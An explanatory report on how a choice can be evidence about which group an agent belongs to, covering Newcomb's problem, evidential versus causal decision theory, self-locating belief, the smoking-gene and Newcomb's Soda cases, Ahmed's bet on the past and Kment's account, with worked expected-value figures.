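# Can a choice change the probability of being in a group? Acausal effects and expected value in decision theory

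## How a choice can bear on which group one belongs to

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she does not know everything that affects the outcome. Often she is uncertain about herself, such as whether she carries a harmful gene or whether she lives near the start of human history or near its end. Her act can be evidence about such a fact without influencing it. If most carriers of the gene act one way and most other people act another, acting like a carrier is evidence that she has the gene, even though whether she has it was settled before she acted. Philosophers have disagreed since 1969 about whether she should take that evidence into account when she decides.

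The same question arises for any class that an agent may belong to without knowing it, such as people with the gene. This report calls any such class a "group". An "acausal effect" is the difference that an act makes to the probability of a fact it does not cause, though some philosophers deny that this difference should be called an "effect".

### Newcomb's problem

The disagreement began with a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor studied her and predicted her choice. He put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected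 her to take both. He is right 99 times in 100, whichever choice people make, and she knows all this.

Everyone who faces the boxes therefore belongs to one of two groups. The predictor expected people in the full-box group to take one box and people in the empty-box group to take both. The agent cannot tell which group she is in, and her winnings depend on both her group and her choice.

| | Full-box group | Empty-box group |
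|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act she would be most pleased to learn she had performed. To evaluate an act, she supposes that she performs it, revises her probabilities as she would on learning any other fact, and works out how good an outcome she can then expect. Her probability of being in the full-box group is 99% if she supposes that she takes one box and 1% if she supposes that she takes both.

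One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Taking one box has the higher expected value even with a much less accurate predictor. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses a predictor that is right 95% of the time, which gives an expected value of 950,000 for taking one box and 51,000 for taking both. One box remains the better choice by this measure as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

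According to causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act with the best expected consequences, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. She cannot influence what the predictor did yesterday, so CDT uses the same probability p of being in the full-box group for both acts. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p is. If p is one half, the values are $500,000 and $501,000; if p is 1%, they are $10,000 and $11,000.

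One-boxers often argue that it is better to be in the group that takes one box, because almost everyone in it got $1,000,000, while almost everyone who took both boxes got $1,000. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the causal theorist's reply that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but upgrading a ticket doesn't make anyone rich. On this view, the one-boxers who got $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, and the two-boxers who got $1,000 would have got nothing by taking one.

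Causal theorists have a second argument, about a friend who has looked inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty. The agent knows this without hearing the advice, so acting against it seems perverse. I don't expect this to persuade a convinced one-boxer, who can reply that an agent who takes such advice very probably has an empty box. Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious and that people divide almost evenly over what it is. They were still divided in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, cited in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, in which 39.0% took both boxes and 31.2% took one.

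### The payoff part and the membership part

Write a and b for two acts, g for a group, P(g|a) for the probability of being in g on the supposition that one does a, and u(a,g) for the value of doing a as a member of g. The two theories then come to this:

EDT: V(a) = Σ P(g|a) · u(a,g)

CDT: U(a) = Σ P(g) · u(a,g), when the act does not cause membership

The sums run over all the groups. The letters come from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who in 1978 distinguished an act's value as news, V, from its usefulness in attaining goals, U; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the history. Many acts do influence some of what matters, and for those the causal formula needs more structure. Brian Skyrms separated the factors K that lie outside the agent's influence from the factors C that lie within it:

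U(a) = Σ P(K) · Σ P(C|K,a) · u(a,K,C)

The outer probabilities are the same for every act, and only the inner ones vary with the act. In the cases discussed here, group membership is among the K's.

To see what the theories disagree about, take the difference between the evidential values of a and b, and add and subtract the same quantity, Σ P(g|b) · u(a,g). That quantity is what a would be worth if doing a left the agent's chances of being in each group just as they are on the supposition of b. Rearranging gives

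V(a) − V(b) = Σ P(g|b) · [u(a,g) − u(b,g)] + Σ [P(g|a) − P(g|b)] · u(a,g)

The sum before the plus sign is the payoff part. It compares the acts within each group. The sum after it is the membership part, which comes entirely from the changed probability of being in each group. For Newcomb's problem, let a be taking one box and b taking both:

Payoff part: 0.01 × ($1,000,000 − $1,001,000) + 0.99 × ($0 − $1,000) = −$1,000

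Membership part: (0.99 − 0.01) × $1,000,000 + (0.01 − 0.99) × $0 = +$980,000

The $980,000 and the −$1,000 add up to $979,000, which is the difference between $990,000 and $11,000. The causal theorist counts only the −$1,000 as a reason.

One weakness of this split is that it depends on how people are grouped. Suppose we group them by whether the predictor is right about them. The chance of being in the "right" group is 99% on either act, so the membership part is zero and the payoff part is the whole $979,000, even though the problem itself hasn't changed. But whether the forecast is right is partly up to the agent, since she can make a forecast of one-boxing true by taking one box. The split separates news from influence only when no available act influences who is in which group. CDT's own formula has the same problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Lewis's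 remedy, which was to allow only states that fully specify how the things the agent cares about depend on her acts.

The other weak point is the order of subtraction. One could just as well weight the payoff part by P(g|a) and the membership part by u(b,g). Both versions give the same split in Newcomb's problem, because the second box adds $1,000 in both groups, but in other cases they can differ. One example is the Prisoner's Dilemma with the numbers in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Two suspects sit in separate cells. If both confess, each serves five years; if both stay silent, each serves one; if only one confesses, he goes free and the silent one serves eight. One suspect cares only about his own sentence and is 80% confident that his partner, who thinks much as he does, will do whatever he does. Under EDT he should stay silent, because he then expects to serve 2.4 years, against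 4.0 if he confesses. His "group" is either the prisoners whose partners confess or those whose partners do not. Counting years as losses, the advantage of 1.6 splits into −2.6 for payoffs and +4.2 for membership with the original weights, and into −1.4 and +3.0 with the other weights.

The gap of 1.2 reflects the fact that silence carries a penalty of three years if the partner confesses but only one year if the partner keeps quiet, so staying silent is evidence that the penalty for silence is small. *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (J. Dmitri Gallow, 2020) draws a similar distinction between two kinds of good news an act can bring: that the world is good in ways beyond one's control, and that the act itself is well placed to improve the world. The membership part as defined above combines the two whenever an act does better in some groups than in others.

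CDT has a related difficulty, since P(g) can change while the agent deliberates. In Death in Damascus, Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will wait for him there. The more the man leans toward Aleppo, the more likely Death is to be there and the better Damascus looks, but once he leans toward Damascus, Aleppo starts to look better. Holding the groups fixed settles Newcomb's problem because taking two boxes pays more in each group. In Death in Damascus, each city is better in one of the groups, so the better choice depends on P(g), which keeps changing with the man's leanings.

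### Control or news

Evidential and causal theorists can agree on the size of the membership part but disagree about what it is. It is acausal only in the sense that P(g|a) differs from P(g|b) although no causal process runs from the act to g. A causal theorist therefore regards it as only information. The predictor filled the box or left it empty yesterday, and today's choice can at most reveal which. Lewis accused noncausal decision theory of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the same complaint as a contrast between efficacy and auspiciousness, on which a good decision aims at good outcomes rather than signs of them.

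People who prefer to speak of control usually begin with exact copies. Suppose two copies of one deterministic program receive identical inputs in rooms too far apart for any signal to pass in time, and each has a whiteboard. Each copy can write any word it chooses and be certain that the same word will appear on the distant board. They ask what more control should require. If someone objects that the program had already fixed the distant copy's behaviour, they can reply that it had also fixed the behaviour of the copy doing the choosing, and that most philosophers do not think determinism takes away an agent's choices. The causal theorist answers that the copying process explains the match, and that two effects of one cause do not control each other.

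Another way to defend control is to say that the agent chooses something more abstract than a hand movement. In logical decision theories, she decides as though choosing the output of her own decision procedure. According to the Alignment Forum article *Newcomb's Problem*, whether the procedure outputs "one-box" is a logical fact, and both the forecast and the act depend on it. An agent who thinks of her choice this way takes one box and considers the presence of the million to be something she settled.

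Part of the dispute is about what "if" means. On a backtracking reading, where one reasons from an act back to what must have come before it, the opaque box would probably have been empty if the agent had taken both boxes. *Two-boxing is irrational* points out that ordinary English allows such readings. For example, one can truly say of a man obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. But the paper also grants that Gibbard and Harper may stipulate that their conditional works differently. I think that is right, so facts about English will not settle which conditional an agent should use when she chooses.

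In 1994, Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour tried to reconcile EDT's formula with taking both boxes. They suggested that a choice is an intervention, meaning a cause that sets the act from outside and that none of the other factors under consideration influences. The Causal Markov Condition, a standard axiom connecting causes with probabilities, implies that an intervention is normally independent of everything it does not cause. So if the agent treats her decision as an intervention, the membership part is zero and V agrees with U.

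Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, identifies two problems with this. First, the axiom does not guarantee independence once the agent has evidence about an effect of her act. Suppose an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do better if the mother smoked, because smoking explains the low weight and makes a genetic condition less likely. Even a perfectly free decision to smoke would therefore be good news about the baby's genes. Second, the axiom concerns objective probabilities, whereas an agent's degrees of belief can reasonably connect things she thinks are causally separate. Stern solves these problems by requiring that, just before a genuine choice, each option have the same objective chance. But someone facing Newcomb's predictor has every reason to think that he can predict what she will do, and therefore that she is not making a genuine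 choice in this sense. The two-boxer has to add that the norms of rationality apply only to the version of her who is making a genuine choice.

I think it is most natural to speak of control with exact copies, who would make the same choice as you even if you chose on a whim, and least natural with a predictor who is right 60% of the time because he bases his predictions on a questionnaire. EDT calculates expected value the same way in both cases, using different probabilities.

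### Updateless choice

EDT and CDT agree again once the agent knows her group. If both boxes are transparent and she can see the million, P(g|a) equals 1 on either act, the membership part disappears, and she takes both. Skyrms noticed an odd consequence in 1982, which is that an evidential agent will pay to avoid free information. Suppose the predictor threatens to show her what is in the opaque box unless she pays him $100,000. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, which is evidence that he predicted this, so her expected payoff is $11,000. If she pays and stays ignorant, she will take one box, and her expected payoff is $890,000.

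An updateless agent would see no need to pay, because she follows the policy that looked best before she made her own observations. If the predictor is forecasting which policy she follows, taking one box whatever she sees has an expected value of $990,000, while taking both has an expected value of $11,000. So when she sees a full box with $1,000 beside it, she leaves the $1,000. One time in a hundred the predictor errs, and she takes a box she can see is empty and still leaves the $1,000. Critics object that she is giving up money with certainty. Defenders reply that only people who would do this see many full boxes. I think a harder question is which observations she should set aside. She must ignore what is in the box but use what she knows about how the predictor works, and there may never have been a time when she knew how it works but not what was in the box.

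### Beliefs about who one is

Newcomb's agent could learn which group she is in from a full description of the world, provided that she could find herself in it. Sometimes that is the only difficulty. Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world, but neither knows which of the two he is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. They lack self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about one's own place in the world rather than about what the world is like. In the example that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), John Perry follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realises that he is that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged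 his cart because he came to believe that he himself was making it.

Lewis thought that decision theory could accommodate such beliefs with very little change, by assigning probabilities to the inhabitants of possible worlds instead of to the worlds. But under the standard rule for revising beliefs, an agent who becomes certain of something stays certain of it forever, whereas someone who is rightly certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon should lose that certainty within the hour. An agent also needs to decide what probability to give each place in the world to begin with. Nick Bostrom's chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* starts with an easy case, in which a hundred prisoners sit in a hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident that his cell is blue, and if every prisoner bets that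 his cell is blue, ninety will win.

In God's coin toss, unlike the easy case, the number of people depends on the outcome. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates one person, in a red jacket. If it lands tails, he creates ten people, one in a red jacket and nine in blue. Everyone knows the set-up and wakes in a separate dark room, and later the lights come on. How confident should a person be that the coin landed heads, before and after she sees that her jacket is red?

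On the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), she reasons as if she were drawn at random from a set of observers, her reference class, in whichever world is actual. Here, that class is everyone God creates. On the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), she favours worlds in proportion to how many observers in them are in her situation.

| Credence in heads | In darkness | In light, red jacket |
|---|---|---|
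| SSA | 1/2 | 10/11 |
| SIA | 1/11 | 1/2 |

In the dark, a follower of SSA puts the odds of heads to tails at 1:1, because everyone in either world wakes in the dark and she has learned nothing. A follower of SIA puts them at 1:10, because tails would put ten people in her position and heads only one. When the light comes on, each sees that she is wearing a red jacket. A random member of the class was certain to have a red jacket on heads and had one chance in ten on tails, so SSA moves the odds to 10:1. SIA moves them to 1:1, because each world contains just one person in a lit room with a red jacket. Seeing the jacket multiplies the odds by ten under both rules, which differ only in their starting odds.

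A person cannot consistently answer one half both in the dark and after seeing a red jacket. A blue jacket would prove tails, so a red one must count against tails at least a little. Bostrom makes this point with a version of the case that has one or two men, with beards instead of jackets. Both rules also give extreme answers when the numbers are large. With a million blue jackets instead of nine, SIA makes a person in the dark about a million to one confident of tails, while SSA makes a person in red about a million to one confident of heads.

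SSA also requires specifying who is in the reference class, and the answer can depend heavily on that choice. Suppose heads now produces one person in a white room and nine chimpanzees in a jungle, while tails produces ten people in white rooms. A person who wakes in a white room should give heads a probability of 1/11 if chimpanzees belong to her reference class and 1/2 if they do not. Under SIA she gives 1/11 either way. Restricting the class to people in exactly one's own situation stops SSA from learning things it plainly should. If heads creates one person in a red jacket and nine in blue, and tails creates ten in red, then having a red jacket is strong evidence of tails, but the restricted class leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. People also disagree about whether to apply SSA or SIA to Sleeping Beauty, who may wake once or twice in a single experiment without remembering the earlier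 waking.

### Which group, how many members, and what they do

When a choice replaces the coin in God's coin toss, that choice may bear on three different things, which are easy to confuse.

A choice may bear on which group the agent is in. In Newcomb's problem, a clear example, the predictor has already filled some boxes and left others empty. One more person's decision does not change the numbers in the two groups, only that person's probability of being in one or the other.

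A choice may also affect how large the groups are through ordinary causes. If someone arranges for God to create another ninety people in blue jackets on tails, then under SSA a person's chance of having the red jacket, given tails, drops from 1/10 to 1/100. The arrangement does nothing to the person in red, but it may change what everyone in the dark should expect about themselves and, if they follow SIA, about the coin. For anyone who cares how many people there are, or how well they live, the size of the groups also affects the payoffs u(a,g), separately from its effect on these probabilities.

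A choice may also be evidence about what other members of the agent's group do. From his own silence, the prisoner can infer that someone who reasons as he does is probably keeping silent too. He learns nothing about which prisoner he is, and the number of prisoners stays at two. Such agents are correlated agents, and the split formula applies to them as long as g stands for what the others do. The name "membership part" then fits only loosely, because the probabilities that change are about other people.

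One act can have all of these effects at once. Suppose a ruler issues a decree that doubles the population. The decree changes the size of a group through ordinary causation. If similar rulers elsewhere face the same decision, her decree is also evidence about what they decide. If she does not know whether she lives early or late in her people's history, the decree may also change the probability that she lives early.

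## The smoking gene: a group fixed by a hidden cause

Suppose a gene causes cancer and also inclines its carriers to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Someone's decision to smoke doesn't change the number of carriers or tell her what other people will do. It is evidence only about whether she is a carrier. Critics of EDT have relied on cases like this since Nozick's 1969 paper, because giving up smoking to lower the probability of being a carrier seems foolish even to many people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem.

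The smoking gene story comes from tobacco companies. When it became widely known in the 1950s that smokers get cancer far more often than non-smokers, the companies suggested that a genetic disposition might explain both the habit and the disease. They were wrong, since smoking does cause cancer. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that they also assumed anyone who believed them would keep smoking, whereas on a simple reading of EDT a believer should quit.

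### The case in numbers

The following numbers are made up for illustration. Half the population carries the gene. The probability that a person has it is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she abstains. She loses 100 units of value if she has the gene, and she gains 1 unit from smoking whether she has it or not.

| | Gene | No gene |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −99 | 1 |
| Abstain | −100 | 0 |

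EDT, as first stated, gives these values:

Smoke: 0.8 × (−99) + 0.2 × 1 = −79

Abstain: 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 0 = −20

Under CDT she uses the same probability p of having the gene for both acts. Smoking is worth 1 − 100p and abstaining is worth −100p, so she smokes. If p is one half, the values are −49 and −50.

Splitting the evidential difference between smoking and abstaining into its two parts gives

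Payoff part: 0.2 × (−99 + 100) + 0.8 × (1 − 0) = +1

Membership part: (0.8 − 0.2) × (−99) + (0.2 − 0.8) × 1 = −60

The evidential and the causal theorist disagree only about whether to count the −60. With these payoffs, an evidential agent would smoke only if smoking raised the probability of the gene by less than one percentage point. Her figures would be the same if smoking switched the gene on, but then a causal agent would also calculate −79 for smoking and −20 for quitting, and would quit.

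Real smoking is a poor example in one way, because readers know that it kills people and find it hard to reason as if it didn't. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, therefore replaces it with chewing gum, which protects against a throat disease that a gene causes. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die of the disease; among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing is safer in both groups, but carriers are more likely to chew. Suppose that 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers have the gene. Then 80.9% of chewers die, against 19.8% of non-chewers. With the weights used above, the payoff part favours chewing by 3.7 percentage points, and the membership part counts against it by 64.8. An agent who follows the simple version of EDT therefore refuses to chew, because chewers are more likely to have the gene.

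The usual complaint is that abstaining only suppresses evidence. The abstainer gives up something she enjoys without changing her genes. If she cares about having cancer and not about knowing whether she has it, she gets nothing in return. Lewis had this sort of behaviour in mind when he wrote that noncausal decision theory "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think he was right about EDT but chose the wrong example. He used Newcomb's problem, where some rivals of EDT also recommend taking one box. The gene case distinguishes EDT from at least one such rival, Yudkowsky's logical decision theory. An agent who follows Yudkowsky's theory takes one box but chews the gum, because her genes, unlike a good forecast, don't depend on what her decision procedure outputs.

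### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT reply that 0.8 and 0.2 are the wrong probabilities for her to use, because they are population rates and she has information about herself that they don't reflect. The gene presumably affects her choice by making her want to smoke, and she can notice that desire. Ellery Eells developed this reply in 1982. It is called the tickle defense, after the "tickle" that a carrier would feel.

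In a hypothetical population of 1,600 people, half carry the gene. Ninety percent of the carriers and 10% of the others feel an urge to smoke. Whether someone acts on an urge depends on things unrelated to the gene, such as the price of cigarettes and who her friends are. Seven in eight people with the urge smoke, as does one in eight without it.

| | Carriers | Non-carriers | Share who are carriers |
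|---|---|---|---|
| Urge, smokes | 630 | 70 | 90% |
| Urge, abstains | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| No urge, smokes | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| No urge, abstains | 70 | 630 | 10% |

Someone who knows only that a person smokes should assign a probability of 0.8 to that person being a carrier, because 640 of the 800 smokers are carriers. The probability for an abstainer is 0.2, because 160 of the 800 abstainers are carriers.

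When the agent chooses, she also knows whether she feels an urge to smoke. Noticing an urge raises her probability of having the gene from 50% to 90% before she decides, and it stays at 90% whether she supposes that she smokes or abstains. Smoking is then worth −89 to her and abstaining −90. If she feels no urge, the values are −9 and −10. In both cases the membership part is zero and the payoff part is still +1, so an evidential agent smokes, as a causal agent does.

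Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, explains the result with a causal diagram. One path runs from the gene to cancer, and another runs from the gene through the urge to smoking. Smoking and cancer are correlated only because the gene causes both, and holding the urge fixed blocks the route between them. Vassend thinks this helps EDT less than its defenders suppose, because choosing which variables to hold fixed imitates causal reasoning. An evidential theorist can answer that the agent needs no diagram because she only has to use all her evidence, which includes the urge. Vassend also objects that if evidential theorists may justify their probabilities in any way they like, nothing distinguishes EDT from causal decision theory. He also describes cases outside the Newcomb family in which the best act is one that won't influence the outcome the agent wants, and argues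 that conditioning on hidden causes does not help EDT there.

The defence works only if the agent knows what she wants and the gene affects her choice only through what she knows. People often misread their own motives, so the first condition can fail in ordinary life. The second fails if the gene also weakens resolve. Suppose that among the 800 people with the urge, 95% of the carriers smoke but only half of the non-carriers do. Then 724 people smoke, of whom 94% are carriers, and 76 abstain, of whom 47% are carriers. Even if an agent knows she has the urge, she assigns the gene a probability about 47 percentage points lower when she supposes that she abstains than when she supposes that she smokes. The membership part therefore returns, at roughly −47, and according to EDT she should abstain.

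Evidential theorists can extend the defence by also counting how tempted she feels as she deliberates as evidence. Richard Jeffrey proposed a stricter test, in which one assesses each act on the supposition that one has already decided on it. If she supposes that she has decided to abstain, she has already taken into account whatever that decision reveals about her genes, and smoking would still be worth 1 more. Abstaining therefore fails the test, while smoking passes it. But the same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem, where Yudkowsky notes that proponents of the tickle defence expect it to recommend taking both boxes. Anyone who was drawn to EDT because it recommended the choice associated with the million dollars may therefore not want to use this defence.

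### Newcomb's Soda

Yudkowsky also devised a case in which the agent has no tickle to notice. In a double-blind trial, an algorithm gives half the participants Chocolate Soda and half Vanilla Soda. Chocolate Soda produces a strong but wholly unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and Vanilla Soda produces the same kind of desire for vanilla. Each participant then chooses one ice cream. After the study, everyone who drank Chocolate Soda receives $1,000,000, and everyone who ate vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Among earlier participants, 90% of those who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk Vanilla Soda.

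| | Drank Chocolate Soda | Drank Vanilla Soda |
|---|---|---|
| Eat chocolate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Eat vanilla | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem with new labels. If the 90% figures apply to her, EDT gives

Eat chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

Eat vanilla: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

The payoff part of choosing chocolate is −$1,000 and the membership part is +$800,000. A causal agent eats vanilla.

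Yudkowsky thinks vanilla is right, although he also thinks one should take one box in Newcomb's problem. He asks what each kind of agent would commit to in advance. Before anyone has drunk anything, a binding resolution to eat vanilla is no evidence about which soda the algorithm will assign. An evidential agent therefore values it at $501,000, against $500,000 for a resolution to eat chocolate. After drinking, she wants to switch to chocolate, even though her payment depends only on what she drank and ate, not on when she decided. Yudkowsky considers this inconsistent over time. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, even a causal agent would commit early to taking one box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill that box.

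He tried both problems on four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box, and all four chose vanilla, though one first said chocolate. Four friends prove very little, but this combination of answers counts against Nozick's 1993 suggestion that people weigh causal and evidential value together and follow whichever has the larger stake, because the stakes in the two problems are the same.

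*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for choosing chocolate. Its main argument is the gap between $900,000 for chocolate and $101,000 for vanilla, which grows as the correlation gets tighter. If only one in a million chocolate eaters had drunk Vanilla Soda, and only one in a million vanilla eaters had drunk Chocolate Soda, then a million people choosing chocolate would collect about $1 trillion in total, and a million choosing vanilla about $1 billion. At a correlation of exactly 100%, a vanilla eater gets $1,000 every time. The essay asks why a causal theorist should treat that case differently from one where the correlation is just below 100%.

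The answer then depends on whether the figures apply to the person choosing. According to the essay, they do if the earlier participants knew what she knows and reasoned as she does. If they chose ice cream on a whim, unaware of the sodas' effect, the figures don't apply to someone who is calculating expected values, and she should eat vanilla. The essay answers the argument from commitment in the same way. If everyone in the trial had made binding resolutions and the 90% figures still held, a resolution to eat vanilla would be evidence of Vanilla Soda, and an evidential agent would resolve to eat chocolate from the start.

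In a comment under *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a reader replies by considering only people who decide by EDT. The algorithm assigned half of them to each soda. If EDT has them all eat chocolate, then eating chocolate is no evidence about the soda within this group. An agent who knows she belongs to the group should therefore put her chance of the million at one half whichever flavor she eats, which makes vanilla worth $1,000 more.

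The arithmetic of the trial supports this reply. If a fraction f of the participants eat chocolate whatever they drank, and the soda completely determines what everyone else eats, then the share of chocolate eaters who drank Chocolate Soda is 1/(1 + f). For that share to reach 90%, f can be at most one ninth. So people whose reasoning leads them to chocolate regardless of the soda must have been a small minority of the participants.

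The essay's author answered that Chocolate Soda might make those who drink it find evidential arguments more convincing. The set-up doesn't rule this out, and if it is true, the 90% figures could hold even among careful reasoners. But someone who accepted EDT years before the trial, and still accepts it for the same reasons, has good reason to think that the drink didn't influence her choice, so the reply seems decisive in her case. The membership part may still be as large as the essay claims for someone who makes up her mind about decision theory after drinking the soda.

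The same essay applies this idea to an extreme case, a game about genes. Carriers of one gene live to 100, carriers of another die at about 40, and a predictor who is never wrong announces that everyone who presses button A has the good gene. The essay recommends pressing A and accepts that in some sense people who do so are choosing their genes. A critic in the comments asked how the predictor could be so reliable. The predictor might invite only people whose way of deciding matches their genes, in which case pressing A is just a genetic test. Or the predictor might interfere with the answers, so that people with the bad gene press B whatever they intend. The critic said that people have a reason to aim for A only if the predictor alters their genes to fit their answers.

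### Betting on the past

Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, argues that the past can matter to a choice without any tampering. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* presents Ahmed's example, "Betting on the Past", with the payoffs below. An agent is certain of determinism, the doctrine that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. She can raise her arm or keep it down. P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws necessitate that she keeps it down.

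| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

She can't influence what happened yesterday or the laws, so a causal agent gives P the same probability for both acts, which makes raising the arm $9 better. Yet she is certain beforehand that if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1, and that if she keeps it down, P is true and she wins $1. For keeping the arm down, the payoff part is −$9 and the membership part is +$11. An agent who counts only the payoff part raises her arm, knowing that she will lose $1.

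Ahmed thinks that she selects among whole possible worlds whose pasts already differed, so she doesn't change the past by keeping her arm down. Given determinism, every world in which she raises her arm already had a past that led to her raising it. A causal theorist who follows Lewis instead holds yesterday's facts fixed and imagines a small violation of the laws, a "miracle", just before the act she doesn't perform. This brings the prospect of $10 into the calculation, although she is certain that no one will ever collect it.

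Ahmed's picture gives a weaker result when applied to the gene. By smoking or abstaining, the agent selects among worlds in which she does that act, but she can abstain and still carry the gene. In the illustrative population, 160 carriers abstain, and they make up a fifth of all abstainers. So a causal theorist could concede the bet but still smoke, arguing that the bet pairs acts with pasts that exclude them, while the gene excludes neither act. To an evidential theorist, the two cases differ only in degree, because the correlation is 100% in the bet and looser with the gene. In practice Ahmed expects EDT to permit smoking in medical cases, because he accepts the tickle defence for them.

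Causal theorists have tried to limit this problem. James Joyce holds that an agent whose act the past has already settled isn't facing a real choice, so she should evaluate her options on the assumption that the past leaves them open. Kment objects with another bet. Someone nearly certain of determinism can bet on it, winning $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing otherwise, or bet against it, losing $1,000,000 if it is true and winning $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, she should ignore the case in which determinism is true, and so bet against it to win $1. Gallow (2023) instead proposes a theory on which the agent could have acted differently without breaking a law of nature or changing the universe's initial conditions. Schwarz explains how the theory is supposed to allow this but is not convinced.

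### Kment's account

Kment accepts Ahmed's verdict on the arm but wants to keep two boxes in some versions of Newcomb's problem. He begins with the facts that the decision leaves causally unaffected, which include the laws and, barring backwards causation, the whole of the past. To assess an act, the agent asks what happens at possible worlds in which she performs it and all of these facts are as they actually are. If the unaffected facts rule the act out, there are no such worlds. Kment therefore has her assess each act on the assumption that the unaffected facts permit it. Writing ◇a for that assumption, his measure of an act, applied to groups, is

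U(a) = Σ P(g|◇a) · u(a,g)

This has the same form as the formulas for EDT and CDT, except that P(g|◇a) takes the place of P(g|a) and P(g).

When the agent is sure that the unaffected facts leave every act open, ◇a is certain, so P(g|◇a) equals P(g) and she chooses as a causal agent would. When she is sure that those facts settle what she does, they permit only the act she performs, so supposing that an act is possible amounts to supposing that she does it. She then chooses as an evidential agent would. If she is unsure, the value of each act is a weighted average of its causal and evidential values. In the bet about the arm she is sure, so she keeps her arm down.

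Kment doesn't discuss a gene, but his formula applies to one directly. Suppose that the original numbers hold, that the agent has noticed no urge, that she is as likely to smoke as not, and that the correlation with the gene is the same whether or not the past settles her act.

| What she believes about the unaffected facts | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| They leave both acts open | −49 | −50 |
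| An even chance that they settle her act | −59 | −40 |
| They settle her act | −79 | −20 |

In the middle row, she starts with a probability of 1/2 that the past settles her act. If it does, there is only a 1/2 chance that it permits smoking, so assuming that smoking is possible lowers the probability that her act is settled to 1/3. The value of smoking is then one third of −79 plus two thirds of −49. With these numbers, she should abstain if she gives determinism more than about a 3.3% chance. Few people who have thought about physics could be confident enough that determinism is false to choose smoking. If she has noticed the urge, though, the gene has the same probability for both acts in every row, so smoking is better by 1 whatever she thinks about determinism.

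Kment has to give up the principle that an act is better if it is better in every state the agent cannot influence. Smoking is better whether or not she has the gene, but on his account it doesn't follow that smoking is the better act. He keeps the principle only for states whose probabilities stay the same whichever act she assumes to be possible. The bet about the arm is an independent reason for this restriction, because the unrestricted principle implies that she should raise her arm.

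A more troubling objection is that the values of the acts can change abruptly. Suppose an agent is certain that the past makes one of her acts 99% likely, but doesn't know which. She then becomes certain that it makes one 99.9% likely, then 99.99%. At each stage both acts remain possible, so the value of smoking stays at −49 and that of abstaining at −50. When she becomes certain that the past settles her act completely, the value of smoking falls to −79 and that of abstaining rises to −20. Kment answers that this jump follows from the reasonable requirement to assess an act on the assumption that it is possible, because the probabilities on that assumption jump too. His explanation of the jump is correct, but a critic can treat the jump as a reason to doubt the requirement. It is hard to believe that a smoker should quit because the past made her act certain rather than 99.99% likely.

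### What people do

Psychologists have tested whether people choose acts because they are signs of something good. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, put 38 undergraduates in a position like the smoker's. According to *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), the students believed they were taking part in research on the "psychological and medical aspects of athletics". Each student held a forearm in circulating cold water, exercised, and then put the arm back in the water. Before the second immersion, the experimenters told them that people have one of two types of heart, that one type goes with a long and healthy life, and that a change in tolerance for cold after exercise indicates which type a person has. Some students heard that long-lived people tolerate the cold for longer after exercise, and others heard that they tolerate it for less time. How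 long a student kept the arm in the water could not improve their heart.

The students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had heard was healthy. Neither exercise nor practice can explain the result, because the two groups shifted in opposite directions. When asked afterwards, most of the students denied trying to change their times, and those who denied it were more likely than those who admitted it to conclude that they had the healthy heart.

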